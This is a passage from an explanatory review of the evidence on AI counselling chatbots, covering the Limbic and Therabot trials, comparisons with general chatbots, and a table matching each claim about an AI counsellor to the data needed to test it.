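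Using real clients also strengthens the second premise. Intelligibberish's *AI Outscores Human Therapists on CBT in Randomized Trial* (2026) describes a trial by the company Limbic, in which 227 people with symptoms of depression or anxiety each had one text-based CBT session with a language model, the same model with Limbic's additional software, or one of six licensed therapists. Raters who didn't know the source of each transcript scored the model with the additional software highest. This is good evidence about how CBT looks in a typed session. It is much weaker evidence about the therapists' usual work, which may depend on speech, and one session can't show who got better.

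### Trials with patients

Only a trial with patients directly tests whether people improve. Therabot is the first generative AI chatbot for mental health with clinical results in a published trial, according to VTDigger's *Can a chatbot be a responsible therapist?* (2026). The trial enrolled 210 adults with depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026) reports that 106 of them used the chatbot for four weeks and 104 had no access to it.

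Therabot users' symptoms fell by an average of 51 per cent for depression, 31 per cent for anxiety and 19 per cent for eating-disorder concerns. These figures include any improvement that would have happened without Therabot, but the falls were significantly larger than in the control group at both four and eight weeks. Users also rated their alliance with Therabot, and the Center for Technology and Behavioral Health's *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment* reports that their ratings were close to those for ordinary outpatient therapy.

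Staff supervised the chatbot during the trial. They stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and corrected 13 inappropriate responses. The results don't support releasing the same chatbot without supervision.

A waiting list also can't show which part of the treatment helped. Users may have benefited from the attention, from writing about their feelings or from expecting to improve. Trials that include a general chatbot help to separate these effects, and so far they disagree:

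- In *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) assigned 185 adults to a solution-focused therapy chatbot, ChatGPT or assessments only. Both chatbots reduced depression compared with assessments alone, with no significant difference between them.
- In *Exploring the Effectiveness of a Psychological Counseling Domain-Specific Chatbot (Nancy)*, Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2026) found that a specialised chatbot reduced depression and anxiety more than ChatGPT did over 28 days.

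The first trial was small enough to miss a moderate difference, so the two results may not really conflict.

The evidence on anxiety is also mixed. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots*, a meta-analysis, found a small to moderate benefit for depression across ten studies (a standardised difference of 0.40) and almost none for anxiety across eight (0.03). Yet in a 12-week trial with university students, those using a conversational AI had lower anxiety at the end than those in face-to-face group therapy, according to ReachMD's *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (2026). The chatbots, participants and comparison groups differ too much for either result to disprove the other.

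Trials also rely on a version of the first premise. Participants in the Therabot trial answered advertisements on Meta's platforms, and people who do that may be unusually willing to talk to a chatbot. Trials are also slow, so developers may have replaced the model by the time the results appear. And trials are too small to rule out rare harms. If none of 106 users had come to serious harm, the true rate could still plausibly be almost 3 per cent.

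Simulation and trials would be more useful together. Researchers could run CARE-Bench on chatbots that have already been tested in trials and check whether the ones it ranks higher helped patients more. A comparison of only two or three chatbots would prove little, but each new trial would add evidence. Until then, a good benchmark score can justify testing a model in a trial but can't replace the trial.

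### The data each claim needs

| Claim about an AI counsellor | Data needed | What exists |
|---|---|---|
| It recognises common counselling skills | Human dialogue with labels from therapists | AnnoMI |
| It gives a good next reply | Real transcripts, with clinicians rating the replies blind | Licensed or private transcripts, few ratings |
| It adapts to different clients | Live conversations with clients whose reactions match real clients' reactions | CARE-Bench, whose realism rests on experts' impressions |
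| It remembers a client and follows up | Linked sessions, including forgotten homework and setbacks | PsychEval and MusPsy, with few setbacks |
| It practises CBT competently | Full sessions with people, scored by trained CBT raters | Limbic's trial, for one typed session; TherapyGym, for short generated dialogues |
| It counsels better than another model | The same clients for both models, and a judge that clinicians have checked on both | CARE-Bench and Ψ-Arena, for older models |
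| It handles vulnerable users safely | Stress tests with high-risk users and ratings checked by clinicians | SIM-VAIL, for up to ten turns |
| It seldom harms anyone | Follow-up of thousands of real users | No open dataset described here |
| Its clients get better | Repeated symptom scores from patients and a control group | Therabot's trial, with staff supervision |
| Its method helps more than a general chatbot does | A trial that includes a general chatbot | Two trials with different results |
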